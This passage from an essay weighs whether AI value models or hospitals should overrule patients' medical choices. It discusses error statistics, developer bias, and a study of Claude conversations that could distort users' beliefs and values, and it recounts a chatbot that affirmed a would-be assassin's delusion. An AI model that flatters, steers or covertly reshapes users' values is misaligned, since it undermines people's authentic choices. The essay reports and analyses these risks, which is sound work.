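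Some people would rather not choose. The value of choosing is a reason to let people choose, but it doesn't justify forcing them to. Chang thinks drifting is a rational response to a hard choice, and Villiger accepts that a drifter could use an AI like a coin toss. A patient who asks her doctor to decide, so that she can spend the month with her children instead of reading about radiation, may be committing herself to something that matters more to her than either treatment.

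On Chang's account, committing to a clear mistake also doesn't make it reasonable. She thinks people can create reasons by committing to something, but only within the limits set by the reasons they already have. Otherwise they could make murder reasonable by committing to it. If Groll is right that Mr. Johnson is making a terrible mistake by risking death to keep a gangrenous toe, Mr. Johnson can't make that choice reasonable by committing to it.

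The claim that choosing forms values is therefore mainly a reason for people to make two kinds of decision themselves. In one, a person has the facts and has thought about them, and neither option is better. In the other, the choice will change what the person cares about. Careers, having children and some serious medical treatments can fit either description. Small decisions can be hard choices too. Chang thinks that even choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven can help to make someone who they are.

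With small decisions, the number a person gives up matters more than any single one. Someone who lets an AI pick tonight's film loses almost nothing, but if it picks every film, book and holiday for ten years, she may end up with few tastes she worked out for herself.

This gives the hospital a reason to defer to the singer if she is still torn after learning the facts, or if the treatment would change what she values. But suppose her *v* is definitely 0.60 and would stay there after either treatment. If she asks for surgery because she thinks *v* is 0.75, she is mistaken about a value she already has. The hospital's reason to defer to her must then come from what her choice expresses, the insult of taking it away, or her right to decide.

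## Error, outside interests and influence as reasons to leave the decision with the person

The doctor can't check whether the singer or the AI is closer to the singer's true *v*. Whoever paid for the AI may have a stake in her choice, and if she has been talking to it for months, it may have influenced her values. These are practical reasons to leave the decision with her, even for someone who doubts that she has a right to it. But practical reasons can stop applying, so it matters whether better AI would remove them.

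### Telling who is right when they disagree

Sealed predictions can show how often a model is right in general, but a doctor facing a disagreement needs to know how often it was right when similar patients disagreed with it. Estimating that rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 disagreements. If 14 percent of patients disagree with the model, the hospital needs about 700 patients. If a better model and better-informed patients disagree only 2 percent of the time, it needs 5,000, and no hospital will ever treat that many professional singers with cancer of the larynx. As AI improves, its average record improves too, but evidence about the remaining disagreements takes longer to collect.

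A patient's disagreement with the model doesn't prove that the patient is wrong. If a hospital counted every disagreement as the patient's mistake, the model would have a perfect record whatever it predicted, and so would a program that tossed a coin for each patient. The developers could never learn from what patients said that their model needed correcting.

Retraining can produce the same result more slowly. Suppose the hospital marks the patients it overrules as confused and trains the next version of the model on those records. The new version will then give less weight to what similar patients say and contradict more of them, so the hospital will mark more patients as confused.

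A disagreement can still be some evidence that the patient is wrong if the model has usually been right in earlier disagreements with patients. But that record is evidence only because the earlier patients' considered conclusions could have counted against the model.

Overruling people also prevents us from getting this evidence. If the hospital gives the singer radiotherapy against her will, nobody learns whether she would have stood by her choice of surgery. If she adapts to the result, as people often do, her contentment may look like proof that the model was right. Doctors may also get worse at catching the model's mistakes. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (Hofmann, 2026) cites evidence that specialists who examine the bowel for cancer lost some of their skill after working with AI.

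### Where a 95 percent accurate model makes its mistakes

Suppose 1,000 patients are choosing between two treatments, 800 with ordinary values and 200 with unusual ones. The model identifies the right treatment for 790 of the first group and 160 of the second, so it is right 95 percent of the time. Patients are right 90 percent of the time, regardless of their values or whether the model is right about them.

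| | Ordinary values | Unusual values | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Model is right | 790 | 160 | 950 |
| Patient and model disagree | 88 | 52 | 140 |
| Model is right in a disagreement | 79 | 16 | 95 |
| Patient is right in a disagreement | 9 | 36 | 45 |

The model makes only 50 mistakes, but 45 of them are among the 140 disagreements, because most of the patients it is wrong about are right about themselves. When a patient disagrees with the model, it is right 68 percent of the time, but only 31 percent of the time if the patient has unusual values.

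The hospital would do better to overrule only patients with ordinary values, but it would first have to identify them. A good model might flag patients whose records resemble few others. It could pick up the singer's unusual occupation, which is in her file, but not her composing, which she has hardly mentioned to anyone.

This problem shrinks as AI improves, but only if its predictions improve for unusual patients too. If the model were right about all 800 ordinary patients and 190 of the unusual ones, it would be right in 92 percent of all disagreements and 68 percent of those with unusual patients. A model that corrected only its ten remaining mistakes about ordinary patients would rise to 96 percent accuracy and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with people like the singer. The digital twins that Zhang and Ma tested had this kind of weakness, since their predictions drifted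 toward the average.

### Who gains from the choice

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003) that individual autonomy is a poor explanation of why consent matters, because people mean many different things by "autonomy". She thought a better reason was that consent gives patients some assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced them. She concluded that consent procedures should let patients withdraw consent and control how much information they receive.

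On this view, the singer's consent is useful even if she judges her own values badly. A hospital that earns more from surgery has to persuade her before it can operate. If a value model decides instead, the hospital or the model's developer need only add 0.05 to every estimate. The singer's would rise from 0.62 to 0.67, just past the two-thirds threshold for recommending surgery, and she could not tell it from an unbiased estimate. An auditor could find the bias by comparing the model's estimates with the considered views of many patients, but only if the developer allowed the audit.

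Social media systems already learn what people respond to and use it for someone else's purposes. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. It adds the probability that a user will like a post, 3 times the probability of a comment, 10 times the probability of a share, and 4 times the expected viewing time. It subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. The formula does not measure whether users are glad to have seen the post.

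Brown argues that such systems frustrate people's second-order desires, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for what people want to want, because behavior such as clicking reveals little about those desires. If a man who has given up drinking lingers over pictures of beer, the system will probably show him more of them.

Human doctors have interests too, and surgeons often earn money by operating. But a patient can get a second opinion from a surgeon at another hospital, whereas one biased model could advise every hospital in a country. The protection also fails if she depends on the system too heavily to notice a change. *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes a thought experiment by Robert Clowes about Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses an app to remember his favorite places in New York. The company introduces a subscription, and the free version replaces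 his list with popular tourist spots. Otto can't object, because he relied on the app to remember what he liked.

More accurate predictions don't remove this reason for deference, and may strengthen it. A company that knew every patient's *v* exactly would also know which patients were close enough to the threshold to push over it. Independent audits, or models that patients own and pay for themselves, would help more than better predictions.

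### A system that changes the values it reports

Consent protects people less when a system can shape what they consent to. Hofmann notes that AI can steer people without their noticing by ordering their options, emphasizing some and setting defaults. If a chatbot talks to someone about her values every day, a model trained on her later messages would reflect values that the chatbot had helped to form.

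In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and two other institutions published the first large study of such influence in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defined a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were false, their value judgments were not authentically their own, or their actions didn't fit their values.

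A single conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe." When the researchers compared the stronger model's ratings with people's, more than 95 percent were within one level. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

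| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | A user trusts only its ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands it decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of at least one type in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those about health.

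They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and no distorted value judgments. The last result is only slightly reassuring, because the method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have shifted may sincerely endorse the new ones.

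Most of these users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or what they should do, and they rarely pushed back on the answer. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, but the share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. Developers who train models on users' immediate reactions could therefore reward answers that users later regret. In the rated sample, potentially disempowering conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

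Sharma and colleagues studied one company's product, used that company's models as judges, and looked at each conversation separately instead of following people over time. They also point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer.

Osler explains the risk of deferring to a chatbot using Eleanor Byrne's idea of "narrative deference," in which one person takes authority over how another tells an important part of her own life story. People may defer to a chatbot especially readily because it can feel like a conversation partner and still seem impartial. Osler also worries about the opposite problem, that chatbots agree too easily. In 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail as he tried to reach Queen Elizabeth II to kill her. He believed he was a trained assassin, and his chatbot "girlfriend" had assured him he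 was.

Influence can be good. Brown points out that people learn who they are partly from others' recommendations. He imagines a mother asking her proud son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Brown thinks algorithms can also help people by prompting them to question who they are, but this works best when users can control the recommendations and learn the reasons for them.

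AI influence is also a problem for deference, because it may have shaped the singer's own answer. If months of talking to a sympathetic chatbot raised her *v* from 0.60 to 0.75, her request for surgery reflects the chatbot's influence as much as any profile of her would. Her doctor should ask when she began to think this way and whom she has discussed it with. But letting an AI decide would be worse, because a system that helped form her answer could then act on it with nobody in between. More capable AI is likely to make this problem worse. Some of the people who tested ACPAgent already changed their minds to agree with it, and a system that converses better could persuade more of them.

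### A general rule or a decision in each case

In the count of 1,000 patients, overruling everyone who disagreed would correct 95 mistakes and create 45, a net gain of 50. Someone who cares only about results might therefore want the hospital to overrule patients whenever the model's record justifies it.

A general rule of deference might still do better, because the power to overrule people wouldn't be used only in those 140 cases. Another 855 patients make choices that are right and match the model's. If a hospital with a financial interest biased the model and wrongly overruled 50 of them, about 6 percent, the whole gain would disappear. Patients might also hide things from their doctors if anything they said could become a reason to overrule them, and the model would then have worse information. A rule that leaves every capable adult's decision alone is easier to enforce, because a court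 can check whether a patient said no without examining the model.

The reply is that the rule harms patients too. The 95 patients whom the model could have corrected get a treatment that doesn't suit them, and some of them may die sooner because of it. The harm also grows as AI improves. With the 99 percent accurate model, overruling patients would correct 99 mistakes and create 9, so the rule would leave a net 90 more patients in every 1,000 with an unsuitable treatment. Good advice would help some of them, but anyone who defends the rule purely by its results has to accept that a sufficiently accurate and trustworthy AI could make it too harmful to keep.

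### What developers tell their models about users' decisions

AI developers face a similar choice between rules and judgment. In its announcement of a new constitution for Claude, the document that describes how its models should behave, Anthropic writes that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore uses rules for some especially high-stakes behavior and relies on judgment for much of the rest.

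An unofficial *Glossary* to the constitution defines respecting autonomy as respecting people's right to make informed decisions about matters within their own lives and purview. Because this is framed as a right, a model that knew a user's values better than the user did would still have to respect it. The definition leaves open how much someone must know for a decision to count as informed.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, covers how they should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, behave safely and "respect user freedom," according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*. The company connects this to its belief that people should be able to understand AI and help to shape it, so that a few people don't control it. An earlier OpenAI summary describes a chain of command in which the company's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a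 product on the model, then the user's. Users can change many default behaviors, but only within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

In Feinberg's terms, this gives users home rule instead of sovereignty. It also affects the problem of outside interests. If a hospital built an adviser on such a model, the hospital would be the developer, and its instructions would outrank the singer's unless OpenAI's own rules protected her. A related criticism of Anthropic appears in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, which describes the constitution as giving Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users.

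### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about whether humanity should let AI make its decisions. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that refusing to hand over other decisions would be similarly irrational or even unethical.

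Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticized what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026) reports a lecture in which he said that people shared this view because they thought a handover was inevitable rather than good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes one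 such person at a large AI company, who told her that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome but that he saw no alternative.

On the day the Axios report appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was desirable in many cases. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

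He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Each side had commercial reasons to sound as though it favored human control, since all these companies sell increasingly autonomous AI and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before. Their stated positions were also close. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea," and Amodei used the same phrase about handing governance to AI (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

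The comparison with self-driving cars works because people agree that crashes are bad and can count them, and because the passenger still chooses the destination. But nobody can count the times a model was right about what mattered to the singer, and choosing between her voice and a better chance of survival is more like choosing the destination than driving the car. Amodei's distinction doesn't clearly settle her case, since an AI could treat selecting her treatment as a task to complete from start to finish. His earlier remark about staying in charge even if that means worse decisions fits better, because it doesn't depend on people deciding well.
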